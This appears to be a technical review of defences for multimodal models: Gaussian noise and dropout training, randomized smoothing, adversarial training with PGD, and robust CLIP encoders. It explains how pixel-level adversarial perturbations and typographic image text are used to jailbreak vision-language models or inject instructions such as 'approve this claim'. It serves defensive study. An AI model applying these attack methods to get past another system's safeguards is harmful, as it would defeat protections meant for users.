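# Noise-based and adversarial training for multimodal models compared with converting inputs to text

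## What are these defences meant to protect against?

A multimodal model is a machine-learning system that takes more than one kind of input, or modality. A common example takes a photograph and a written question and answers in words. Others combine a table of figures with a free-text description, or video with sound. Extra modalities give a model more information, but each can go wrong in its own ways. Cameras add noise, people leave forms partly blank, and a hostile user can alter an image in ways that nobody reading the accompanying text would notice.

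Researchers have tried two broad kinds of defence. One trains the model on damaged or adversarial inputs. The other leaves the model unchanged and alters its inputs before it processes them, in the extreme case by replacing every image, recording or table with a written description.

### How the models are built

A typical vision-language model has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors of numbers (embeddings). A projection layer converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted vectors along with the text prompt and produces the answer.

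LLaVA, an open-source model used in much of the defence research, follows this plan closely. In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced it, an encoder g turns an image X into features Z = g(X), and a trainable matrix W maps these to H = WZ, a sequence of "visual tokens" with the same dimension as the language model's word embeddings. The encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of image and text encoders trained to give matching images and captions similar embeddings. The language model is Vicuna. A later version, LLaVA-1.5, replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network, as *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes. Both versions keep CLIP's encoder frozen, an arrangement that *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a recent overview, treats as a minimal template for the whole class. Models that use CLIP's encoder therefore inherit any weakness in it.

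Images are also easier to attack than text. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, point out that images occupy a continuous, high-dimensional space, while text consists of discrete tokens. An attacker can therefore change a pixel very slightly, but can only change text by whole tokens.

Older multimodal systems compute one embedding per modality and join them. *MultiBench* (2021), a test suite of 15 datasets built mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the simplest version, late fusion, in which a separate encoder processes each modality, the system concatenates the resulting vectors, z = [z₁, z₂], and a classifier predicts the label from z. The encoders can have different architectures. *Text-centric Alignment for Multi-Modality Learning* (2024), for example, uses a Vision Transformer for images, an FT-Transformer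 for tables and a Longformer for text. The classifier learns that certain positions in the vector belong to the photo and others to the table, so a missing or misplaced input can disrupt its predictions.

### Four disturbances

The mildest threat is random corruption, such as the grain in a photo taken in a dim room. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tests models on everyday damage of this sort, including fog, blur and compression. *MultiBench* catalogues equivalents in other modalities, such as static on an audio track, lost time steps in a sensor reading, and deleted or swapped cells in a table. The corruption used in experiments can be severe. In *Enhance Modality Robustness in Text-Centric Multimodal Alignment with Adversarial Prompting*, Tsai, Yen and colleagues (2024) add Gaussian (normally distributed) noise to images at levels from 10% to 90%, and delete between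 10% and 50% of the words in a text and between 10% and 90% of a table's columns. This damage isn't chosen with a particular model in mind, so average performance is the natural measure.

Sometimes a whole modality is missing, as when a pet-adoption listing has no photo. Tsai and colleagues use listings from PetFinder, a Malaysian adoption site, where the task is to use an animal's photo, written profile and a table of facts such as breed and age to predict how quickly someone will adopt it. They remove modalities at random and, for models that work on embeddings, fill the gap with zeros. They also shuffle the order of the modalities. A language model still has the same information if the photo's description comes before the profile instead of after it, but a fusion classifier may receive table features in the positions where it was trained to receive photo features.

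A bounded adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that an attacker has chosen to make the model fail. Think of a seller who alters the pixels of a product photo, too slightly for a shopper to notice, so that a marketplace's automatic check describes a banned item as a toy. Malik and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

δ* = argmax L(θ; x + δ, p, y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the image, p the prompt, y the correct output, θ the model's weights and L the loss, which grows as the correct output becomes less probable. The attacker looks for the change δ that maximises the loss without changing any colour value in the image by more than the budget ε. With ε = 8/255, each value can change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. This is an untargeted attack. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses an output and minimises the loss for that output instead. The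 usual way to find δ is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and brings δ back within the budget after each one.

Misleading content can be plainly visible. For example, someone writes "approve this claim" on an insurance form and photographs it, and the model treats the writing as an instruction. In *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) show a harmful variant in which the image contains the phrase "hack into someone's bank account" in plain type, while the innocent-looking typed question only asks how to carry out the activity shown. A pixel budget is irrelevant here because the writing is meant to be legible. The line between misleading content and random corruption is not perfectly sharp. Saxena and colleagues include text overlays and watermarks in their set of corruptions, where the lettering is clutter, but such text becomes misleading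 content when the words bear on the answer.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build a defence and the data the system receives in use. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) divides shifts into synthetic and natural. Synthetic shifts modify existing images, and the paper includes adversarial perturbations in this group along with noise and simulated fog. Natural shifts use unmodified images from a different source, such as ObjectNet, a collection of images of familiar objects in a variety of scenes. Synthetic shifts are easy to define and to reproduce on any image, but natural shifts have no formula, so a developer cannot generate them on demand and add them to the training set.

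For comparing defences a finer division is useful, because a method can cope with one kind of novelty and fail on another:

- The corruption may be new. A developer who trained a model with Gaussian noise finds that users send blurred or badly resized pictures.
- The attack may be new, either in its budget or in its type. Training at a budget of 4/255 leaves open what happens at 8/255, or under a different search method, or when the attacker gives up on pixels and writes on the image.
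- The domain or the task may change. A captioning system built on holiday snaps receives an X-ray, or a model for pet listings has to price holiday homes.
- The combination of modalities may change. Tsai (2025), in *Generalizing Large Language Model Usability Across Resource-Constrained*, a doctoral dissertation, calls this modality mismatch: training fixes one set of modalities, and the inputs in use may match that set, contain only modalities absent from training, or mix the two.

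### Changing the weights or changing the input

A model f with weights θ gives the answer f(x; θ) to an input x. Gaussian noise augmentation, dropout (which switches off random internal units during training) and adversarial training all produce new weights θ′, so the deployed system computes f(x; θ′). An input transformation T changes the input and keeps the original weights, so the system computes f(T(x); θ). T might blur the image slightly or replace it with a caption. The method of Gou and colleagues is an input transformation that requires no training. It replaces the image with a caption when the model classifies its own first answer as unsafe.

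A single system can use both families of defence. Tsai and colleagues convert photos and tables into text and train a downstream model on that text. In their best-performing version, a language model first distorts the training text to push predictions towards the wrong label, so this version combines text conversion with a form of adversarial training. A good score for it does not show how much the conversion contributed, so their separate results for plain conversion are important.

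### What the attacker knows

The strength of an attack, unlike that of corruption, depends heavily on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute the gradients that the search for δ* above requires. A black-box attacker ordinarily has none of these and can only submit inputs and observe outputs, or prepare a perturbation on another model and hope that it transfers. Papers do not all use these terms in the same way. Malik and colleagues evaluate random image transformations in what they call a black-box setting, but their attacker is much stronger than most readers would expect from that label. It has the architecture, weights and gradients, and does not know only which transformation the user applies before the model runs.

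An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. If the defence applies a random blur, the attacker searches for a perturbation that works on average over many random blurs. If the defence converts the input to a caption, the attacker attacks the captioning system.

Adversarial training stores the defence in the weights, so an ordinary white-box attack on the trained model also attacks the defence. With an input transformation, the same attack may not account for the defence at all, because the attacker optimises against f while the deployed system runs f on T(x). If the attacker did not know about the transformation, a high score is therefore weaker evidence of security than the same score for an adversarially trained model. Tests with no attacker are weaker evidence still. Saxena and colleagues state that they do not consider adaptive attackers. The noise, reordering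 and missing-input tests of Tsai and colleagues involve no attacker; "adversarial" in their title refers to how they make training text.

### How researchers score the results

Accuracy is the share of correct answers, and it is used for classification and for questions about images. Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's aim, so lower is better for the defender. The denominator varies, because some researchers count only inputs that the model answered correctly before the attack.

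The usual measure for harmful requests is the harmless rate, which Gou and colleagues define as the proportion of all responses that are harmless. GPT-4 judges the responses first, and people check its verdicts. If any harmful response counts as a successful attack, the attack success rate is one minus the harmless rate. A model that refuses every request scores 100%, so the harmless rate means little without a measure of usefulness on ordinary questions.

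Captions need a different score, since two good captions of one picture may share few words. *CIDEr* (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014) introduced a metric of the same name that measures how close a caption comes to the consensus of human captions for the same image. The metric counts runs of one to four words in each caption and gives less weight to runs that are common across the dataset. It then computes the cosine similarity between the weighted counts of the candidate and those of each human caption, and averages the results. The widely used variant CIDEr-D adds safeguards against gaming the metric and multiplies the score by 10. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) scored an extra human caption for each image against the other human captions and obtained 0.854 with five references per image and 0.910 with forty. Papers often multiply the score by 100, but the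 result is not a percentage, and a strong captioning model can exceed 100.

Retained performance is the score under disturbance divided by a stated reference score on clean inputs. If accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.60, the drop is 20 percentage points and the retained performance is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. If the score measures error, so that lower is better, retained performance is the clean error divided by the error under disturbance.

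The trouble with the ratio is that a poor starting point flatters it. In these invented cases each model's own clean accuracy is the reference:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under disturbance | Drop | Retained performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 20 points | 0.75 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 5 points | 0.90 |
| C (always gives the same answer) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 points | 1.00 |

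C has perfect retained performance and A has the worst of the three, though A gives the most correct answers in both conditions. A defence can similarly get a good ratio by making the model less accurate on clean inputs.

Taori and colleagues deal with the problem by using two measures of robustness. In their example, one model drops from 0.80 to 0.75 under a shift and another drops from 0.90 to 0.76. The second still has the higher score after the shift, but it has lost far more. They define effective robustness as ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁), where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy under the shift, and β(acc₁) is the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same standard accuracy achieve. Relative robustness is the change in acc₂ that an intervention brings. They want both measures to be positive because an intervention can raise ρ while lowering both accuracies. That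 combination is rare in multimodal work too. *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that several of the best-performing fusion methods lose accuracy faster than others after an adjustment for their clean scores.

The choice of reference matters as much as the formula. Tsai and colleagues label a column "Drop", but it lists retained performance, so an entry of 0.945 corresponds to what their text calls a 5.5% drop. Dividing their PetFinder accuracies by these entries gives a clean reference accuracy of about 0.42 for every method. Sharing one reference removes the bias in the table above, because the ratio is then only accuracy on another scale. However, the ratio then cannot distinguish a method that collapsed under the disturbance from one that was already weak on clean data.

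A useless image doesn't bring the ratio down to zero either, because a model can often guess from the question alone. Saxena and colleagues measured this by removing the images. On MMBench, which relies on visual detail, Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy fell from 88.4% to 40.2%, a retained performance of about 0.45. On MMMU-Pro, which relies more on reasoning, it fell from 31.5% to 24.4%, a retained performance of about 0.77.

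## What do Gaussian noise and dropout teach a model?

Gaussian noise augmentation is the simplest of the training defences. Before each training step, the developer adds an independent random number to every colour value of the image and keeps the correct answer as it was. Training then looks for the weights θ that minimise

J(θ) = E[ L(θ; x + σz, y) ]

As before, L is the loss, x is the image and y is the correct output. The formula omits the prompt. The vector z holds independent standard normal numbers, σ sets the strength of the noise, and E is the average over training examples and draws of z. Unlike an adversarial perturbation, the change to the image is random.

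### What the average penalises

A second-order Taylor expansion around a clean image x gives

L(x + σz) ≈ L(x) + σ zᵀ∇L(x) + (σ²/2) zᵀHz

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. Now average over z. The middle term vanishes, because z is as likely to point in one direction as in the opposite one. In the last term, the product zᵢzⱼ averages 0 when i and j differ and 1 when they are equal, so only the diagonal of H survives:

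J(θ) ≈ E[ L(x) + (σ²/2) tr H(x) ]

The trace, tr H, adds up the curvature of the loss along every pixel axis. Training with noise is therefore roughly the same as training on clean images with a penalty on weights that make the loss curve sharply upwards around the examples. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) gives the same derivation and compares the result to Tikhonov regularisation, a classical penalty on large weights. For a linear model w·x with squared error, the comparison is exact because the penalty is σ²‖w‖².

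The expansion only holds close to x, and the noise people use moves the input far from x. A standard normal vector in d dimensions has a length of about √d. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has d = 150,528 values, so with σ = 0.1 (on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1) the noisy image lies about 39 units from the clean one. At that distance the curvature at x only partly explains the noise's effect, so it is safer to say that the model learns to answer correctly on grainy pictures.

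High dimension also explains why this training offers little protection against an attacker. If the loss climbs steeply in one direction, random noise typically moves the image about σ along it, while an attacker can use a perturbation of the same total length to move the image about 388σ in that direction. The direction that matters most to the attacker therefore has little effect on the loss averaged over noise.

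Wang and colleagues also argue that noise training preserves performance on clean images because zero-mean noise leaves the average training gradient unchanged. This conflicts with their own expansion. If the average gradient were unchanged, the curvature penalty would not affect the weights, and the noise would do nothing. Experiments are needed to determine whether noise training reduces accuracy on clean images.

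### Where the noise goes in

The x in the objective doesn't have to be an image. For audio, a developer can add noise to the waveform samples or to the spectrogram, a chart of frequencies over time that many audio encoders take as input. For text, a developer can add Gaussian noise only after the model has turned the tokens into embeddings. Image and audio embeddings can take noise too.

Where noise is added determines which parts of the model can learn from it. Pixel noise passes through the image encoder, so a trainable encoder can adapt to it. Noise added to the embedding reaches only the later layers, and a frozen CLIP encoder stays as sensitive to pixel noise as it was before training.

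If A is the matrix of derivatives of the embedding with respect to the pixels, small pixel noise with standard deviation σ produces noise in the embedding with covariance σ²AAᵀ, which is largest in the directions to which the encoder is most sensitive. Gaussian noise added directly to the embedding is equally large in all directions, so it imitates a grainy photo poorly. A σ of 0.1 is visible but modest on pixels, but it could be trivial or ruinous on an embedding, depending on the typical size of the embedding's entries.

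### Randomized smoothing

A noise-trained model may do well on average, but the training comes with no promise about any particular image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain such a promise by also adding noise when the model is in use. They take a classifier f, run it on many noisy copies of the input, and return the most common answer:

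g(x) = the class c for which P( f(x + σz) = c ) is largest

Call the probability of the most common class p_A and that of the runner-up p_B. Their theorem states that g gives the same answer for every perturbation δ with Euclidean norm ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function: Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28, because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 with probability 0.9.

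The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. The attacker shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers that give the top class probability p_A before the shift, the one whose top-class probability drops most has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its top-class probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). With p_A = 0.9, σ = 0.25 and a shift of length 0.2, this is about 0.69, so the vote still returns the top class. The probability reaches one half, where the vote could flip, when ‖δ‖₂ = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The theorem holds for any f, and Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed without further assumptions.

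For σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.32. This is far smaller than the changes used in attacks on multimodal models. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 4/255 gives a norm of (4/255) × √150,528 ≈ 6.1, about 19 times the radius. A norm of 0.32, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by only about 0.2/255. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the smoothed classifier will resist an attack at 4/255, though the attack may still fail.

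More noise buys a larger radius and costs accuracy. These are the results of Cohen and colleagues on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with the best σ for each radius:

| Radius | Accuracy on clean images | Correct and guaranteed at this radius | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

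This method can't certify a radius of 6.1 in practice. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from samples. Even if the model gave the same answer on every noisy copy, certifying a radius of 4σ would take about 100,000 samples. With that many samples, a radius of 6.1 would need σ above 1.5, and clean accuracy is already down to 44% at σ = 1. Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise before their content disappears, but the norm of a fixed change per value also grows with resolution, so higher resolution doesn't close the gap.

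The vote is useful only if f can recognise noisy images. Training on clean photographs does not prepare a classifier for inputs like x + σz, so Cohen and colleagues train f with Gaussian noise of the same σ. The guarantee applies to g, the averaged predictor, which means a single pass through a noise-trained model has no certified radius, however much noise was used in training.

The averaging takes a lot of computation. Certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 samples took 110 seconds. Prediction without a certificate took 100 samples and 0.15 seconds, but the procedure gave no answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close, and an attacker can deliberately push an image towards such near-ties. The method is also harder to apply to models that write free text, because the theorem relies on votes for classes, and two runs of a chatbot on two noisy copies will rarely produce the same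 sentence. A developer has to reduce the output to a few categories, such as yes and no, or harmful and harmless, and the guarantee then covers only the category.

### Noise fine-tuning of vision-language models

Wang and colleagues tried noise augmentation on three released vision-language models: InternVL2-8B, LLaVA-v1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-13B. They first tested the unmodified models with ordinary noise (σ = 0.1), and all three became less helpful and more toxic. Four newer models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaMA-3.2-Vision-11B, also gave more toxic answers under noise.

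To make three models more robust, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned them on a new dataset, Robust-VLGuard. It contains 4,467 general instructions, with detailed answers that GPT-4V helped to write, and 2,000 safety examples. Half of the safety examples come from VLGuard, an earlier safety dataset in which the image matches the harmful request. The other half have either an unrelated image or none. During training, each image had a 70% chance of receiving Gaussian noise, with σ drawn at random between 0.01 and 0.15. Wang and colleagues tuned the vision encoder using LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices in place of the full weights. They also tuned MiniGPT-4's projection layer because this made the model more robust, but doing the same in the other two models led to overfitting. Three passes over the data took about three hours on one A100 graphics processor.

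They measured helpfulness with MM-Vet, a set of varied questions about images whose answers GPT-4 marks. To measure toxicity, they gave the models 1,200 prompts that tend to draw out offensive text and counted the responses that an automatic classifier rated above 0.5 on any of its toxicity scales. The table shows scores on clean images, then scores under noise of σ = 0.1, all in per cent.

| Model and training | Helpfulness: clean → noisy | Toxic responses: clean → noisy |
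|---|---|---|
| InternVL2, as released | 59.9 → 54.4 | 50.5 → 57.2 |
| InternVL2, VLGuard | 42.9 → 42.6 | 27.7 → 39.9 |
| InternVL2, Robust-VLGuard with noise | 56.2 → 52.5 | 29.9 → 34.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.5, as released | 33.0 → 31.3 | 57.7 → 60.1 |
| LLaVA-v1.5, VLGuard | 28.8 → 29.8 | 50.3 → 52.3 |
| LLaVA-v1.5, Robust-VLGuard with noise | 30.3 → 29.8 | 43.6 → 42.3 |
| MiniGPT-4, as released | 26.7 → 24.0 | 34.8 → 44.1 |
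| MiniGPT-4, VLGuard | 17.5 → 17.6 | 41.3 → 43.7 |
| MiniGPT-4, Robust-VLGuard with noise | 26.9 → 27.3 | 16.0 → 16.5 |

Toxicity fell sharply in all three models after the noise fine-tuning, but two of them became less helpful on noisy images. InternVL2's helpfulness score fell from 54.4 to 52.5 and LLaVA's from 31.3 to 29.8, while MiniGPT-4's rose. InternVL2's retained performance, which is its noisy score divided by its clean score, still rose from 0.91 to 0.93 because its clean score fell further than its noisy one.

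Wang and colleagues' ablations on InternVL2 don't show how much of the safety gain comes from the noise. They varied the ratio of general to safety examples and the number of passes over the data. More safety data and more passes each led to fewer toxic responses, but additional passes expose the model to both more noise and more safety examples. Repeating the same training on the same data with clean images would isolate the effect of the noise, but the ablations don't include that run. The VLGuard models apparently trained without noise, but they can't serve as the comparison because their training data also differed.

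The table allows a rough estimate of how much the noise augmentation helped. On clean images, toxic responses fell by 20.6 points for InternVL2, 14.1 for LLaVA and 18.8 for MiniGPT-4. On noisy images, they fell by 22.7, 17.8 and 27.6 points. The extra improvement under noise is therefore 2.1, 3.7 and 8.8 points, and the rest probably comes from the safety examples. Even the extra improvement might not be due to noise augmentation, because a model that refuses more consistently could also be steadier on noisy images. The test noise was also within the range used for training, so these results only cover noise similar to what the models had already seen.

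A PGD attack with a budget of 32/255 undid much of the gain. Under this attack, the fine-tuned models gave toxic responses 70.6%, 62.5% and 53.7% of the time, in the order of the table. MiniGPT-4 as released gave them 59.4% of the time, so fine-tuning lowered its rate by less than 6 points under attack, compared with almost 19 on clean images. This fits the argument about directions above, and it is why Wang and colleagues then pair the fine-tuned models with a diffusion model that cleans the image first.

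### Dropout of units and of whole inputs

Dropout disturbs the inside of the network. For each training example, every unit hᵢ in a layer is multiplied by a random mask:

h̃ᵢ = mᵢhᵢ / (1 − p)

with mᵢ = 0 with probability p and mᵢ = 1 otherwise. With p = 0.5, the values (2, 4, 1) and the mask (1, 0, 1) give (4, 0, 2). The division by 1 − p keeps the average of h̃ᵢ equal to hᵢ, so the developer can switch dropout off once training ends.

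Dropout is itself a kind of noise. The masked value has mean hᵢ and variance hᵢ² · p/(1 − p), and the same second-order expansion as before gives a penalty of

( p / (2(1 − p)) ) · Σ hᵢ² · ∂²L/∂hᵢ²

Gaussian noise adds noise of the same scale to every entry of an embedding, whereas dropout perturbs each unit in proportion to its value. Dropout therefore penalizes a unit most when its value is large and the loss is sharply curved in that unit. This tends to make the network spread its evidence over many units instead of relying on a few.

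This is no preparation for a missing photo. Suppose an image embedding has 768 entries and dropout removes each with probability 0.5. All of them vanish together with probability 0.5⁷⁶⁸, or about 10⁻²³¹, so training never includes the case. Modality dropout does include it, by using a single mask for each modality:

h̃ₘ = rₘhₘ, with rₘ = 0 or 1 for the whole of modality m

If the mask rₘ = 0, the entire photo or table becomes a vector of zeros. With three modalities, each dropped independently with probability 0.3, all three are present in 0.7³ = 34.3% of training examples. One is missing in 44.1%, two in 18.9%, and all three in 2.7%. When all three are missing, the model can learn only how common each answer is, so a developer may prefer to redraw the masks for those examples.

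The zeros mark an input as missing, and a missing input has to be marked the same way in training and in use. A model trained with zeros may react unpredictably to a grey placeholder image, because its encoder turns the image into an ordinary non-zero embedding. A special mask token or a learned "null" embedding can replace the zeros.

In a 2016 paper, Neverova and colleagues introduced ModDrop, a version of this method for gesture recognition. In 2022, Ma and colleagues asked whether multimodal transformers are robust to missing modalities, and later work has taken up the question for larger models.

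### Missing inputs in recent multimodal models

A model trained on complete inputs can do worse without the image than a model trained only on text. In *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared the two in 27 combinations of architecture and dataset. The architectures included BLIP-2, a vision-language model that they fitted with a classifier head. Without the image, the model trained on text and images scored lower than its text-only counterpart in every combination. Some margins were negligible. On Hateful Memes, a dataset of memes to classify as hateful or not, one fusion model scored 68.96 against 68.99 for its text-only counterpart, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 between runs. Other margins were very large, especially on SNLI-VE, where the task is to judge whether a sentence follows from a picture.

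One remedy that Sui and colleagues tested is closely related to modality dropout. It trains the model on every example both with and without its image, whereas modality dropout decides at random whether to include the image. The table gives F1 scores on SNLI-VE. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 100. The last column adds the reported gains to the scores in the column before it.

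| Model | Image present | Text-only twin | Image removed | Image removed, after joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention fusion | 86.64 | 81.85 | 66.35 | 79.92 |
| CLIP, mean pooling | 76.62 | 76.52 | 74.15 | 76.31 |
| BLIP-2 | 81.72 | 77.51 | 70.64 | 75.05 |

Joint training closed about 88% of the gap to the text-only twin for the fusion model, 91% for CLIP and 64% for BLIP-2. It lowered performance by 0.5 to 1.4 points when the image was present. No model outperformed its text-only twin, so a developer who expects images to be absent most of the time would get better results on this task by keeping a second, text-only model.

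The dropout rate also matters. *AffectVerse* (2026) reports that, without modality dropout, an emotion recognition model scored 5.12 points lower on incomplete inputs than on complete ones. At a rate of 0.15, this gap shrank by 63% and the score on complete inputs fell by 0.57 points. At 0.30, the gap was only 0.66 points, but the score on complete inputs was 1.95 points lower than without dropout. If the gaps and the complete-input scores refer to the same dataset, the score on incomplete inputs was almost the same at both rates, just under 62%, and the smaller gap at 0.30 came entirely from worse results on complete inputs.

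Dropping modalities at random may be wasteful when one dominates. Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, worked with a two-armed robot whose control model combines camera images, written instructions and motor currents. They used the model's attention weights to estimate how much it relied on each modality, then dropped the one it relied on most with a probability that rose to 0.6 and returned to zero before training ended. They also added a loss term that rewarded even attention across the three modalities.

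The robot then attempted six tasks five times each. With ordinary training, it succeeded in 14 of 30 trials, but in only 2 of 30 when it lost all camera images at random in 10% of its planning steps. With targeted dropout, it succeeded in 15 of 30 trials in each condition. With random modality dropout, it succeeded in only 4 of 30 trials with the cameras working normally, and 95% of the attention still went to vision at the end of training.

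Each task had only five trials, and the totals don't show how results differed between tasks. The targeted version never closed a zipper, while ordinary training did so in three of five trials. The random version also lacked the additional loss term, so random selection alone may not explain its failure, as Shikada and colleagues acknowledge. The cameras cut out only briefly, so the trials did not test permanent loss of vision.

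A model can be prepared for incomplete inputs without training on them. *Buffer replay enhances the robustness of multimodal learning under missing-modality* (2025) describes a method that trains only on complete image-text pairs and still scores 78.91 from text alone and 72.05 from images alone on Food-101, a dish-recognition dataset.

There is much less evidence on models that write free text, such as LLaVA. Sui and colleagues tested only classification and multiple-choice questions, and *MissMAC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of missing modalities in emotion and sentiment analysis, leaves multimodal language models of this type to future work. These models can also fail in a way that a classifier's score doesn't measure. When a photo is missing, a chatbot could ask for it, but it may instead claim that the text is sufficient and then change its answer when the photo arrives. *I Don't Miss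 You, but I Do* (2026) calls this a "silent sufficiency failure" and proposes to detect it by restoring the missing input and comparing the two answers. Modality dropout as described here trains a model to answer every time an input is missing rather than ask for it.

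## How does adversarial training work in a multimodal model?

Noise augmentation lowers the average loss over random changes to an image. Adversarial training lowers the loss for the worst change within a budget. The developer looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, p, y) ]

The inner maximum is the untargeted attacker's search for the most harmful change δ. The outer minimum then adjusts the weights so that the correct output y stays probable even on the altered image. Madry and colleagues established this approach for image classifiers in 2017. A classifier only has to get one label right, but a model such as LLaVA writes sentences, so Malik and colleagues add up the loss over the tokens of the correct answer:

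L = −Σₜ log P( yₜ | earlier tokens, x, p )

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a neural network. Training approximates it with projected gradient descent.

### The PGD loop

For each batch of training examples, the computer does the following:

1. Draw a random starting change δ, with every entry between −ε and ε.
2. Run the model on x + δ and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ.
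3. Add α to each entry of δ where the gradient is positive and subtract α where it is negative, that is, δ ← δ + α · sign(∇L).
4. Project δ back into the budget by cutting every entry off at −ε and ε. Also cut x + δ off at the lowest and highest possible colour values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Hold δ fixed and take one ordinary training step, which changes the weights θ to lower the loss on x + δ.

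With a budget of 4/255 and a step size α of 2/255, one colour value might start with a change of +3/255. If the gradient there is positive, the step raises the change to +5/255 and the projection cuts it to +4/255. If the gradient is negative at the next step, the change falls to +2/255. Although the method is called projected gradient descent, these steps are meant to increase the loss. A targeted attack subtracts the signed step instead of adding it.

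The loop uses only the sign of the gradient because the budget applies to each colour value separately. Close to the current image, a change Δ raises the loss by about Σ gᵢΔᵢ, where g is the gradient. If no Δᵢ may exceed α in size, this sum is largest when every colour value moves by the full α in the direction given by the sign of gᵢ, even where gᵢ is tiny.

Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the model, so developers keep the search short during training, often two to ten steps. Researchers who test the finished model usually search for much longer. A model can therefore resist the perturbations used in training but fail against those found by a longer search.

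### Why random noise misses the worst case

An attack outdoes random noise of the same total length by a factor of about √d. A simple linear score gives the same factor when the budget limits each colour value instead. Let s(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with d colour values and every weight wᵢ equal to 1/√d. An attacker who adds ε to every value raises the score by

d · ε · (1/√d) = ε√d

If each value instead changes by +ε or −ε at random, most of the changes cancel. The average effect on the score is zero, with a standard deviation of ε. The attacker's effect is √d times as large as this standard deviation, again about 388 times for a 224 × 224 colour image. With ε = 4/255, the random change typically moves the score by 0.016 and the attacker moves it by 6.1, although each colour value changes by the same amount in both cases. The random change would have the same effect as the attacker's only if all 150,528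 signs matched the attacker's.

With unequal weights, the factor is Σ|wᵢ| / √(Σwᵢ²). It is 1 if the score depends on a single colour value and reaches √d if all the weights are equal in magnitude. An image model that combines weak evidence from thousands of pixels is therefore much more vulnerable to an attacker than to noise.

The training penalties show the same gap. For a linear model with squared error, noise adds σ²Σwᵢ² to the average loss, whereas the worst perturbation increases the size of the error by εΣ|wᵢ| before squaring. In the example above, if the model makes no error on the clean image and σ = ε = 4/255, its average loss is 0.00025 under noise and 37 under attack. Adversarial training therefore pushes the optimiser much harder to change these weights.

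### Training the image encoder by itself

Many vision-language models use CLIP's image encoder, so a developer can make the encoder robust once and put it into all of them. Mao and colleagues took this route with TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which uses the labelled photographs of ImageNet. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, write its loss as

L_TeCoA = −log( exp(f_y) / Σₖ exp(fₖ) ), with fₖ = cos( φ(x), ψ(tₖ) )

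Here φ is the image encoder, ψ is the text encoder and tₖ is a phrase such as "A photo of a goldfish". PGD searches for a perturbation that moves the image's embedding away from the correct class name and towards the others. Training then moves the embedding back towards the correct name.

Schlarmann and colleagues see two faults in TeCoA. Its training only takes account of ImageNet's class names, so it can badly distort the embeddings of anything else. Its loss also uses the cosine, which ignores the length of an embedding. If training doubled the length of an image's embedding, the loss would stay the same, but LLaVA's projection layer would receive numbers twice as large as those it learned to handle.

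Their own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), needs neither labels nor the text encoder. It keeps a frozen copy φ₀ of the original image encoder and minimises

L_FARE = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖ φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x) ‖₂²

The new encoder is trained to keep its embedding of a perturbed image close to the original encoder's embedding of the clean image. The perturbation budget includes δ = 0, so the loss can be small only if the two encoders also embed clean images similarly. LLaVA can then use the new encoder without retraining. Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that switching encoders changes the cosine similarity between an image x and any text by at most 2‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖₂ divided by the larger of ‖φ(x)‖₂ and ‖φ₀(x)‖₂, where φ is the new encoder and φ₀ is the original.

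FARE also shows why PGD needs a random start. When training begins, φ and φ₀ are identical, so the distance at δ = 0 is zero. This is its minimum, so the gradient is also zero, and PGD starting from δ = 0 would never move.

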